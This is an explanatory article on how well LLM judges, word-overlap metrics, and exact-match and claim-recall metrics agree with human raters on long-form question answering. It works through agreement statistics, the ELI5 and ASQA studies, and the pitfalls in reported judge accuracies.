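# How well GPT-4 judges agree with human raters on long-form question answering, compared with overlap and claim-recall metrics

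## Long-form answers, ways of scoring them, and measures of agreement with people

Long-form question answering (LFQA) is the task of answering a question with a paragraph or more of free text. A large language model (LLM) usually writes the answer, sometimes using documents from a search engine. A typical question is "How do jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?", whereas "What is the capital of Peru?" needs only a one-word answer.

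Research on long-form question answering often uses two datasets. One is *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019), which contains 272,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where volunteers explain things in simple language. For each question, the answer with the most votes is the reference answer, the human-written text that a metric or rater uses as a guide. These answers average about 130 words.

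*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) contains 6,316 factual questions whose right answer depends on how one reads them. For example, "Who ruled France in 1830?" has two answers because a revolution that year replaced one man with another, and a good long answer names both and explains the change. Each question comes with a list of the short answers to its different readings and one or two human-written paragraphs of about 65 words.

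It is not always clear which questions count as long-form. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reviews six earlier definitions that do not quite match and proposes a stricter one, under which a long-form question expresses one well-defined need for information, calls for several sentences of explanation, and cannot be answered with a single fact or a yes or no. The France question does not fit this definition neatly, since it looks like a request for a name. Even with a definition, five annotators reached only moderate agreement on which questions in a batch of difficult cases qualified.

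Long answers are harder to score than short factual ones because many different answers can be good, so a program can't check them against a list of acceptable strings. In ELI5, 63% of the questions had at least one other answer that passed the same vote threshold as the reference. Stelmakh and colleagues also measured how much wording two human answers to the same question share, on a scale from 0 to 100. The figure was 16.9 in ELI5 and 49.6 in ASQA, where it was higher in part because the writers worked from the same list of short answers. A metric that rewards similarity to one ELI5 answer will therefore give a low score to another that readers also liked.

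A long answer can also be partly right. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, describe two answers to the question of why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. One offered a single hormonal theory, while the other covered hormones and environmental causes. The expert preferred the fuller answer but noted that both had missed genetics, so "correct" and "incorrect" describe both answers poorly. For this reason, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, treat the correctness of a long answer as a score between 0 and 1, on which reasonable evaluators can differ.

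Researchers have tried four kinds of automatic score:

- An overlap metric, such as ROUGE or BERTScore, counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, or measures how similar their word embeddings (numerical stand-ins for meaning) are.
- Exact-match recall is the share of a question's listed short answers that appear word for word in the long answer.
- Claim recall is the share of claims drawn from the reference answer that the generated answer supports, according to an entailment model, which is a model that decides whether one text supports another.
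- An LLM judge is a large language model, often GPT-4 or GPT-4o, with a prompt that tells it to score or compare answers.

A human or automated judge can either score one answer at a time or choose the better of two. Jahan and colleagues argue that choosing is generally easier, and much of the human data on LFQA consists of choices. But a choice doesn't show how good either answer is, and both may be bad. A single choice therefore can't be converted into a score, though scores can easily be converted into choices by taking the answer with the higher score. The measures of agreement a study can use depend on whether it collected scores or choices.

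### Measures of agreement

Suppose that people have given each of $n$ answers a score $h_i$, and that a metric has given the same answers scores $m_i$. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})(h_i - \bar{h})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2 \; \sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{m}$ and $\bar{h}$ are the averages of the two sets. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The formula subtracts each set's average and divides by its spread, so the result doesn't depend on whether the metric's scores are high or low overall.

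Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores, so only their order matters. Kendall correlation is the number of answer pairs that the metric and the people rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs, with various adjustments for ties. The three correlations can differ widely on the same data. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, added one extreme point to a small set of invented scores and got a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a Kendall correlation of 0.82.

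Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the metric's score and the human score:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

Lower is better, and the number only makes sense if both scores use the same scale.

For choices between two answers, the usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the metric and the human rater rank the same answer higher. Random guessing scores about 0.5. Ties complicate this measure, and LLM judges produce many of them. In the translation data that Deutsch and colleagues studied, a GPT-4 judge gave equal scores to between 47% and 70% of pairs, depending on the language, while two metrics with continuous scores tied on less than 1.5%. They propose counting a tie as correct when the humans also tied. Dropping ties, or counting them all as errors, gives a different accuracy for the same judge.

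Kappa measures agreement on labels, such as "pass" and "fail" or "first answer" and "second answer", after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed share of agreement is $p_o$. The share expected by chance, $p_e$, is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If both raters use two labels equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5, so agreeing on 80% of cases gives a kappa of 0.6. Cohen's kappa applies to two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to more.

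These measures can diverge widely. In an invented example, two metrics score five answers that have human scores from 0.6 to 1.0.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Pearson | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | | |
| Metric A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Metric B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.45 | 0.16 |

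Metric A scores every answer 0.4 below the human score, so its MAE is 0.40, but it puts all ten pairs of answers in the right order and correlates perfectly with the human scores. Metric B is much closer to the human scores on average, but it orders only two of the ten pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

A low MAE is easy to get when the human scores are close together. A metric that gave every answer 0.8 would have an MAE of 0.12, better than either, but its correlation with the human scores would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

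Correlation shows whether a metric can separate better answers from worse ones, while MAE shows how far its scores would be from the human scores they replaced. Metric A would be fine for ranking, and adding 0.4 to its scores would fix it entirely, provided that the offset stayed constant on new answers. Without that correction, it would do badly with a pass mark. At a pass mark of 0.75, people pass three of the five answers and metric A passes none, which gives a kappa of 0. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports correlation, MAE and kappa together because a judge that is strict by a constant amount can correlate well with human graders and still give scores far from theirs.

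A real metric, used to score ASQA answers, behaves somewhat like metric A. Stelmakh and colleagues had a reading-comprehension model try to answer each version of the question from the long answer alone. Across six sources of answers, four systems and two groups of people, the metric's scores had a correlation of 0.994 with human checks. But the scores were too low for all six sources. The best human-written answers got 77.4 out of 100 from the metric and 94.3 from human checkers. (The checkers saw 45 questions and the metric covered the whole development set, so the gaps are approximate.) The metric therefore ranked the sources almost perfectly but understated the share of versions of the question that their answers covered.

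### Human agreement as the yardstick

A pairwise accuracy of 0.70 is not far below the rate at which two people agree. Xu and colleagues hired experts to choose between pairs of long answers in their own fields, and the experts agreed with one another on about 80% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.65 in history down to 0.40 in economics. For WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web before it answers, agreement among raters was 73%. These disagreements mostly reflect different reasonable priorities, such as completeness or clarity, rather than carelessness. Agreement also varies with the material. Huang and colleagues' three annotators agreed less on ELI5 answers than on ASQA answers. An automatic score that stands in for one more rater can fairly be expected to match people only about as well as they match one another.

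Agreement between human raters is a useful benchmark, but a metric can exceed it. If raters share a view of which answer is better, but each departs from it at random 16% of the time, two raters will agree on about 73% of answer pairs. A metric that captured the shared view perfectly would agree with any one rater on 84%.

The same arithmetic explains why an average of several raters makes an easier target than one rater. Each person's score mixes a judgement that others share with quirks that they do not, and averaging cancels much of the quirkiness. The Spearman–Brown formula puts a number on it. If $R_1$ is the reliability of one rater (roughly, the correlation between one rater's scores and another's), then the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is

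$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

and no metric can be expected to correlate with that average above $\sqrt{R_k}$. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, worked this out for SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries with several human ratings each. For coherence, the reliability of one expert was 0.56 and that of a panel of three was 0.79. The best attainable correlation is then about 0.75 against one expert and 0.89 against the panel, for the same judge and the same summaries.

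It is common but unfair to compare a judge's correlation with the average of several raters to the raters' correlations with one another. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that an LLM judge correlated far better with the average of 16 experts than the experts did with one another, and concludes that the judge tracks the experts' collective opinion more consistently than any one expert tracks another. That may be so, but the average is an easier target than a single expert. The experts' average correlation with one another was only 0.158. If they all correlated equally, a typical expert would, without being any more skilled, reach about 0.34 against the average of the other 15, more than double the benchmark used for the judge.

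A fair comparison between an LLM judge and human raters holds out one rater at a time and compares that person with the pooled score of the rest. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) did this for three software-engineering benchmarks on which earlier studies had tested LLM judges. On all three, the best judge from the earlier work scored below the held-out human overall. GPT-4 had appeared to beat people on the commit messages (notes that programmers attach to code changes) that raters disagreed about most, but its lead in judging how well a message explains the change shrank under the fairer comparison. These benchmarks don't test long-form question answering, but the same statistical problem arises wherever a study averages its raters.

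A judge's agreement with people can also depend on who those people are, so a claim that it "agrees with humans" is incomplete unless the study identifies the raters. SummEval has ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers on the same summaries. Narayanan found that one judge, an open model from the Qwen family, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings predicted the rest of the crowd's quite well (about 0.62), so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. They seem to have been rating something different from what the experts rated, and the experts' average predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. The two groups also worked under different procedures, so expertise may not be the cause.

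### Pooled and within-system correlation

Most studies collect answers from several systems. They can pool all the answers and compute one correlation, or compute a separate correlation within each system's answers. The results can differ greatly. Suppose a strong system has two answers that people score 0.8 and 0.9, and a weak system has two that they score 0.2 and 0.3. A metric gives the strong pair 0.9 and 0.8 and the weak pair 0.3 and 0.2. Within each system, the metric reverses people's ranking, so the correlation is −1. Across all four answers, the correlation is 0.95, because the metric also scores the strong system higher and the gap between the systems is much larger than the differences within them.

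The pooled correlation can also fall below the within-system one if a metric orders each system's answers correctly but scores all of one system's answers too high, perhaps because they are longer.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, computed the alternatives on 30 sets of human ratings, covering summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and text written from structured data. They also included a third option, which averages each system's scores first and correlates only the averages. Here are their results for GPT-4-turbo scoring on a 1–5 scale and for ROUGE-L, an overlap metric:

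| | System averages | All outputs pooled | Within one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.53 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

All three columns describe the same scores, so a paper could accurately report either 0.92 or 0.31 for GPT-4-turbo's agreement with people. On these tasks, ROUGE-L did not distinguish a given system's better outputs from its worse ones, but a reader who saw only the 0.53 would not know this.

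The within-system figure tends to be lower partly because one system's outputs are often similar in quality, so noise in the scores has a larger effect. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examines a similar problem in machine translation. It starts from the finding that leading metrics had correlations with human ratings as high as 0.9 across a large group of systems. The correlation dropped sharply when only the best systems were compared, and was sometimes negative among the top four. The 0.994 for ASQA calls for the same caution because it comes from six sources whose human scores ranged from 8 to 94.

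Gao and colleagues tested 12 measures and found that pooled Pearson correlation was the best at telling two metrics apart. It also gave the most stable ranking of metrics when they split the data in half. These are good reasons to use it for comparing metrics. But a developer who wants a judge to catch the bad answers of one deployed system needs the within-system correlation, and some papers do not make clear which of the two they report.

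## Word-overlap metrics against expert judges: the ELI5 studies of 2021 and 2023

Early work on ELI5 scored answers with ROUGE-L, a metric that Lin (2004) introduced in *ROUGE* for comparing computer-written summaries with human ones. Two good summaries of one article will share many words because both have to stick to its text, but answers to an open question aren't tied to a single text in this way. Two studies tested whether ROUGE-L and its successors still work for such answers, the first with volunteers and the second with paid experts.

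### How ROUGE-L and BERTScore work

ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest list of words that appear in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose that the reference has $m$ words, the answer has $n$, and the longest common subsequence has $L$. Recall is $L/m$, the share of the reference that the answer matches, and precision is $L/n$, the share of the answer that matches the reference. The usual score, F1, combines them:

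$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Take the question of why ice floats, with the reference "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water." Here are two answers:

- "Ice floats because it is more dense than liquid water." This is wrong, but nine of its ten words match in order, so it scores 18/20, or 0.90.
- "Water expands when it freezes, so the solid sits on top of the liquid." This is right, but the longest common subsequence is just "it … liquid", so it scores 4/24, or 0.17.

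The second answer also shares the word "water" with the reference, but this doesn't raise its score because "water" comes first in the answer and last in the reference.

BERTScore tries to give credit for paraphrase. A language model turns each word of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and on the words around it. The metric then computes the cosine similarity of every reference word $x_i$ with every answer word $y_j$, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. For each reference word it keeps only the best match in the answer, and the average of these is recall. Doing the same from the answer's side gives precision:

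$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(x_i, y_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \max_{i} \cos(x_i, y_j)$$

F1 again combines precision and recall. "Solid" can now get partial credit for its similarity to "ice", but "more" and "less" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors tend to be similar too. If the wrong answer's nine shared words each score 1 and "more" scores 0.9 against "less" (invented numbers), its F1 is 0.99. The correct paraphrase would need a near-perfect match for every word to beat that. BERTScore therefore narrows the gap between the two answers but still gives the wrong one the higher score.

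### Trivial answers against real systems

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that retrieved Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer from them. The system topped the public ELI5 leaderboard, whose main score was an answer's ROUGE-L, set to zero if the top retrieved page did not match one that human annotators had marked as supporting the answer. The team then tested whether a high ROUGE-L meant a good answer by scoring text that did not answer the question. One such text was the question itself, copied five times because longer outputs tend to score higher. Another was a random answer from the training data to a different question. For comparison, they scored the longest human answer to each question against the other human answers (there were about 12 per question).

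| | ROUGE-L, validation questions | ROUGE-L, test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random training answer | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG (earlier system) | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR (earlier system) | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| The new system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | not available |

On the validation questions, copying the question beat both earlier systems, which also used retrieved passages. On the test questions, it beat RAG and scored half a point below BART + DPR. The copied question contains the names and topic words that a real answer would reuse. The random answer lacks these words and gets its points from the style and common words that ELI5 answers share.

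The new system also outscored the longest human answers, but volunteers usually preferred the human ones. Of their 203 ratings, 68% favoured the human answer, 14% favoured the system's and 18% were ties. With a different setting for how the system picks its words, 72% favoured the human answer and 17% the system's. On a question about shielding electronics, a human answer scored 18.6, an unrelated answer about fast and slow lanes scored 19.4, and a repetitive answer from the system scored 24.8.

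The comparison is slightly biased against the human answers, because Reddit users can read earlier answers and may avoid repeating them, which lowers the overlap. This could explain the low human score, but not why a copied question scores higher than a working system.

ROUGE-L did agree with people in one experiment. When Krishna and colleagues gave their system random Wikipedia passages instead of relevant ones, its ROUGE-L barely moved, from 24.4 to 24.2. The volunteers also saw little difference, with 40% preferring the answers written with relevant passages, 33% preferring the others, and the rest calling it a tie. The system's answers evidently didn't depend on the passages it retrieved, partly because at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data. Copying the longest answer from the seven most similar training questions scored 21.1, again ahead of both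 earlier systems.

The volunteers were mostly computer science graduate students, and they found the job hard. Each pair took about two minutes, the topics were often unfamiliar, and many answers were partly right. They said experts would be better at judging whether an answer was correct.

### What the experts chose, and why

Xu and colleagues hired such experts through the freelancing site Upwork. Thirty-five candidates took a paid trial and 13 stayed on, all with at least a bachelor's degree in their field. They compared pairs of answers to 140 questions, 20 in each of seven fields. In 75 pairs, they compared a highly upvoted Reddit answer with one from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. In the other 65, they compared a highly upvoted answer with a human answer that had fewer upvotes. The questions were posted after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the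 answers.

An expert chose the better answer, noted whether the decision was difficult, and wrote a paragraph explaining the choice. This took 15 to 30 minutes per question, far longer than the volunteers spent in 2021. The 260 judgments cost $845.

| Field | Experts | Fleiss' kappa | Chose the model over a human | Chose the answer with more upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 0.52 | 53% | 77% |
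| Physics | 2 | 0.50 | 65% | 50% |
| Chemistry | 1 | – | 50% | 70% |
| Economics | 2 | 0.40 | 90% | 60% |
| Law | 1 | – | 90% | 60% |
| Technology | 1 | – | 60% | 40% |
| History | 3 | 0.65 | 24% | 80% |

Three fields had only one expert each, so agreement between experts is unknown there. In the other four, the kappas correspond to agreement on roughly 70% of pairs in economics, 75% in physics, 76% in biology and 83% in history, if the experts picked the first and second answers about equally often. Experts agreed more when people had written both answers.

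Xu and colleagues report that experts chose the model's answer 61.8% of the time, an average that weights every field equally. Weighting every judgment equally lowers the figure to about 54%, because history had the most judgments and its experts strongly favoured the human answers. The human-written history answers were also by far the longest, at 356 words on average.

As the last column shows, experts chose the more upvoted answer only 62% of the time on average, and no more often than chance in physics and technology. ELI5's reference answers are the ones with the most votes, so even a metric that measured closeness to the reference perfectly would be an unreliable guide to which answers experts prefer.

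To learn why raters preferred one answer over another, the team read 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 from the crowdworkers who had rated answers for WebGPT. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers put more weight on brevity and specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. The two groups rated different questions, which may explain part of the difference between them.

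### How the metrics did on the expert pairs

The team then checked how often 12 automatic metrics picked the same answer as people, on the expert pairs and on two older collections: the WebGPT comparisons and those from the 2021 study. The reference-based metrics included BLEURT, a language model trained to predict human quality ratings from a text and its reference. The team also fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model on the WebGPT comparisons, so that it read a question with two answers and named the better one. Here are the main results, as the percentage of pairs on which each method matched the human choice:

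| | Expert pairs | WebGPT, human v. model | WebGPT, model v. model | 2021 study, human v. model | 2021 study, model v. model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 58 | 53 | 53 | 43 | 52 |
| BERTScore | 57 | 57 | 51 | 46 | 61 |
| BLEURT | 62 | 52 | 54 | 42 | 56 |
| Pick the longer answer | 68 | 52 | 57 | 61 | 48 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 | 69 | 55 | 59 | 60 | 51 |
| Always pick the human | – | 61 | – | 81 | – |
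| Agreement between people | 80 | 73 | 73 | – | – |

Always choosing the longer answer agreed with the experts on 68% of their pairs, which beat all three reference-based metrics and came within a point of the best trained one. That score partly reflects these particular pairs. The same rule fell to 48% on one of the other sets, and when WebGPT's raters judged whether a human or a model answer was more coherent, the shorter one won 62% of the time. Longer answers can cover more, and the experts cared about completeness, but the rule doesn't account for whether the extra words are padding or wrong.

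In the 2021 study's human-against-model pairs, all three reference-based metrics matched people's preferences less often than a coin toss would. People chose the human answer in 81% of those pairs, while the metrics tended to score the model's answer higher. Krishna and colleagues had found the same reversal in average scores. The 2021 study shows it in individual pairs, and in metrics that use word meanings as well as word overlap.

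The expert set is small. The results for ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEURT cover only 109 pairs, because the history questions had no spare human answer to use as a reference. The 95% margin of error on 109 pairs is about 9 points either way, so ROUGE-L's 58% is compatible with guessing. The results for the length rule and the fine-tuned GPT-3 cover 129 pairs, with a margin of about 8 points, which is too wide to show which of the two is better.

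The number of pairs seems to have fallen from 140 to 129 because the two physicists or the two economists split on the other 11, leaving no majority choice. Counts elsewhere in the paper of the pairs on which all experts agreed fit this exactly. If so, the metrics' test was easier than the human figure of 80% suggests, because it excluded some of the most contested pairs and, in biology and history, used the majority choice rather than one person's. The metrics' agreement with the experts was still well below 80%.

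ELI5 may be close to a worst case for word-overlap metrics. ROUGE-L agrees better with people on WikiEval, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia articles.

### The case against one overall score

Xu and colleagues conclude that a single score for the overall quality of a long answer is not meaningful, mainly because experts who disagreed had often noticed the same things and weighed them differently. For example, one answer to a question about how a loudspeaker plays many frequencies at once compared sound to ocean waves. One physicist rejected it because ocean waves are transverse (the water moves up and down as the wave travels along) while sound waves are longitudinal. The other chose it because the comparison made the idea easy to grasp. Both were right about the answer, but they disagreed about how to weigh accuracy against clarity.

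Some qualities of a good answer also conflict. A complete answer is rarely the most concise one, so any overall score weighs these qualities in a way that readers may not agree with. The team sees the weak results of the metrics trained on overall preferences as further evidence against relying on a single overall score, and recommends scoring factual accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding separately.

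Some evidence suggests that metrics agree better with human judgments of one aspect of an answer than with overall preferences. QAFactEval, which checks whether source documents support an answer, was close to chance on overall preference in the WebGPT data but matched 69% of judgments about factual accuracy, more than any other metric. However, the accuracy comparison used only 149 pairs of answers, and a model trained on overall preferences alone matched 65% of the same judgments. QAFactEval also needs source documents, which may be missing or wrong.

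The data do not support so strong a conclusion. Two experts agreed on about 80% of pairs, but would have agreed on only half if overall quality meant nothing. An overall preference is therefore informative, and a developer choosing between two systems has to weigh their strengths somehow. Still, an overall score should be reported with the separate ones because, as in the loudspeaker case, two answers with the same total can suit quite different readers.

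### Later LLM judges on the same data

An appendix to the 2023 paper contains an early trial of an LLM judge. The team prompted text-davinci-003, another GPT-3 model, with two worked examples and asked it to choose between answers. It agreed with the experts on 40 of 49 pairs (82%), ranging from 62% in physics to 100% in history. The experts had been unanimous on all 49 pairs, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model would do on harder ones.

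In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024) later ran newer models on the expert data to compare it with their own, larger benchmark. GPT-4o matched the experts 70.0% of the time, GPT-5 68.9%, and Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller open model from Alibaba, 74.2%. The GPT-4o and GPT-5 results look like almost no progress over the length rule's 68%.

However, these percentages probably have different denominators. No whole number of correct answers out of 129 gives 70.0% or 74.2%, while 182 and 193 out of 260 do. The judges therefore seem to have been scored on all 260 individual judgments, including those where experts contradicted one another. On that set, a judge that always sided with the majority would get only about 91%. The length rule would also drop, to roughly 65% if it worked equally well in every field, which would put GPT-4o about 5 points ahead of it. Since the 260 judgments cover only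 140 pairs, the margin of error is about 8 points, too wide to confirm a lead of that size or to rank Qwen2.5-32B above GPT-5.

Under the standard prompt in *LFQA-E*, the judge compares both answers with a reference and may call them equal. The experts worked without a reference, and their data has no ties. Fan and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the prompt or how they counted a judge's ties. If a tie counted as an error, the reported accuracy would understate how often the judge was right when it chose an answer.

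Two other papers report higher scores for GPT-4o on this data. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024), which introduces a family of judge models, reports 75.0% for GPT-4o, 77.0% for an early-2024 version of GPT-4 and 69.9% for the older GPT-3.5. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), from a company that makes judge models, reports 76.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's three scores therefore span 6.5 points, close to the 7.1-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in *Foundational Autoraters*. Differences in prompts and settings probably explain the spread.

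The expert data also separates strong judges from weak ones poorly. *Atla Selene Mini* reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model, scores 73.0% on it, only 3.5 points below GPT-4o. The gap between the two is almost 10 points on RewardBench, a broader test of choosing between answers. The Selene Mini model beats GPT-4o on RewardBench, 89.1% to 84.6%, but loses to it on the expert data, 68.8% to 76.5%.

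If the later papers did score against individual judgments, the fairest human comparison is how often one expert agrees with another. The paper's own estimate of that rate is 80%, and the kappas for the four fields with more than one expert suggest a figure in the high seventies. GPT-4's 77.0% is close to both. On this small set, the better GPT-4 results therefore match an individual expert's judgments about as often as a second expert would, and much more often than ROUGE-L did on its easier version of the test.

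## Exact-match recall and claim recall: how they are computed and what they miss

Exact-match recall and claim recall start from a short list of things that a good answer should contain and count how many of them it does, whereas overlap metrics compare all the words of an answer with all the words of a reference. Both recall metrics are part of ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. ALCE uses exact-match recall for ASQA and claim recall for ELI5, with 1,000 questions from each. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found nine studies that had reused the benchmark.

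The two metrics have the same form. If the list for a question has $n$ items, the answer's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the credit for item $i$. The benchmark then averages the scores over all questions. The metrics differ in where the items come from and in how a program decides the credit.

### Exact-match recall and Disambig-F1 on ASQA

The items for an ASQA question are its different readings. Each reading consists of a rewritten question, such as "Who won the 2013 mayor race in St. Petersburg, Florida?", and a short answer. Stelmakh and colleagues dropped questions with more than six readings, so every list has between two and six. Exact-match recall takes three steps:

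1. Normalise the long answer and the short answers. ALCE follows the convention of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, which puts everything in lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the".
2. Search the long answer for each short answer as a string of characters. Some short answers have aliases (other accepted forms), and any of them will do. A match earns 1 and a miss earns 0.
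3. Divide the number of matches by the number of readings.

The search ignores everything around the string, including word boundaries, so "10" would match inside "2010".

Disambig-F1 is the ASQA metric described earlier, and its averages correlated at 0.994 with human checks. A reading model trained on SQuAD 2.0 tries to answer each rewritten question from the long answer. Each question's score is the F1 between the model's reply and the listed short answer, computed as in ROUGE-L except that shared words count in any order.

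A short answer now earns credit only if the reading model can match it to the right question. The second version of SQuAD includes questions that the text can't answer, so the model can also return no answer, which scores 0.

Gao, Yen and their co-authors left Disambig-F1 out of ALCE because they found it less stable, though they give no figures. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) later found that Disambig-F1 agreed with human raters less well than plain exact match did.

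### Claim recall on ELI5

ELI5 has no short answers to search for, so ALCE makes its items from the Reddit answer that serves as the reference:

1. The GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 reads the question and the Reddit answer, along with three worked examples that the researchers wrote by hand. It then writes three claims that the Reddit answer supports, averaging 14 words each.
2. An entailment model called TRUE reads the generated answer and one claim at a time, and outputs 1 if the answer supports the claim.
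3. The score is the share of the three claims that the answer supports.

TRUE has 11 billion parameters and was trained on six datasets of labelled text pairs. It is named after *TRUE* (2022), which compared methods for checking whether a text agrees with its source, not whether it is factually correct. Claim recall has the same limit. It measures whether an answer makes the same points as the Reddit answer, so an answer can score well even if both are wrong.

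### One answer scored three ways

Take the question "When was the first Moon landing?" and this invented answer:

"The Soviet probe Luna 2 crashed into the Moon in Sept. 1959. Luna 9 did not land softly on February 3, 1966, but broke apart. Apollo 11 carried the first people there on July 20, 1969, and they stayed for a month."

The sentence about Luna 2 is right. The one about Luna 9 is wrong, because the probe did land softly on that date. The date for Apollo 11 is right, but its crew stayed for less than a day. Suppose the list has no aliases, the three claims state the same three facts, and TRUE makes no mistakes.

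| Reading | Listed short answer | Answer is right? | Exact match | Disambig-F1 | Claim recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First craft to reach the surface | September 1959 | Yes | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First soft landing | February 3, 1966 | No | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| First people | July 20, 1969 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **2 of 3** | **0.67** | **0.50 or 0.83** | **0.67** |

Exact match misses "Sept. 1959" but counts the date in the false sentence about Luna 9 as correct. These two mistakes cancel out, so its score equals the share of readings that the answer gets right. An average over many questions can hide errors in the same way. Disambig-F1 gives half credit for "Sept. 1959", which shares one of two words with the listed answer. Its credit for the Luna 9 date depends on whether the reading model misinterprets the negation. None of the three metrics deducts anything for the month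 on the Moon.

### How the two papers tested their metrics

The ASQA team judged the answers themselves, without knowing which source had produced each one. For each reading of 45 questions, they decided whether the long answer contained enough information to answer that reading correctly. Four of the six sources were automatic: the top passage from a search system and three versions of T5, a language model that the team trained on ASQA. The other two were groups of people, one with the list of short answers and one without.

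| Source | Exact-match recall | Disambig-F1 | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, no passages | 10.3 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| T5, one passage | 33.6 | 21.2 | 25.7 |
| T5, five passages | 41.0 | 26.4 | 28.0 |
| Top retrieved passage | 45.0 | 25.8 | 36.1 |
| People without the list | 51.8 | 39.0 | 52.7 |
| People with the list | 98.4 | 77.4 | 94.3 |

Stelmakh and colleagues report correlations with the human check for Disambig-F1 but not for exact-match recall. In the averages above, exact-match recall correlates with the human check at about 0.99, nearly the same as Disambig-F1, and ranks all six sources in the same order as the human check. This correlation should be read with the same caution as the 0.994.

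Unlike Disambig-F1, exact match was 2 to 13 points too high for all four automatic sources. For T5 with five passages, the gap would mean that nearly a third of the matched strings did not answer their version of the question. This comparison is also approximate.

The paper also compared answers in pairs and recorded which made the better overall impression. The correlation with these preferences was 0.93 for Disambig-F1 and 0.82 for ROUGE-L. For exact match, the correlation calculated from the averages is about 0.90.

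Gao, Yen and colleagues tested the two steps of claim recall separately. They read 120 claims generated from 40 Reddit answers and found that 112 were relevant to the question and faithful to the Reddit answer. They then judged whether 40 generated answers supported these claims, and TRUE's judgments matched theirs on 80.0% of the 120 answer-claim pairs.

That 80% is weaker evidence than it seems, because most claims are unsupported. TRUE marked only 12% of the claims as supported in answers from ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) with five retrieved passages. If the 40 answers were similar, then 8% of their claims were actually supported if every "yes" from TRUE was wrong, and 32% were if every "yes" was right. A program that always answered "no" would have been right between 68% and 92% of the time. Without a breakdown of TRUE's errors, the test doesn't establish that TRUE did better than such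 a program.

The paper does not compare final scores from exact-match recall or claim recall with human judgments of correctness. Its abstract reports a strong correlation between ALCE's metrics and human judgments, but the evidence for this concerns citations. Workers also rated the helpfulness of answers from three systems on a scale from 1 to 5. The ELI5 averages were 3.5 to 3.6, while the same systems' claim recall was 10% to 12%. Helpfulness ratings don't measure correctness, and the researchers noted that most answers were fluent and on topic despite factual differences. Still, a claim recall of 12% means that the answers rarely made the three points the program checked for, not that 88% of their content was wrong.

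### Good answers with low scores

An answer can lose credit for using a spelling or phrase that isn't on the list. One ASQA question lists "four seasons" and "4 seasons" as separate short answers, and the instructions allowed the human writers to use either. The writers' software warned them whenever a listed string was missing, which a system under test doesn't get, and this helps explain why the people with the list scored 98.4.

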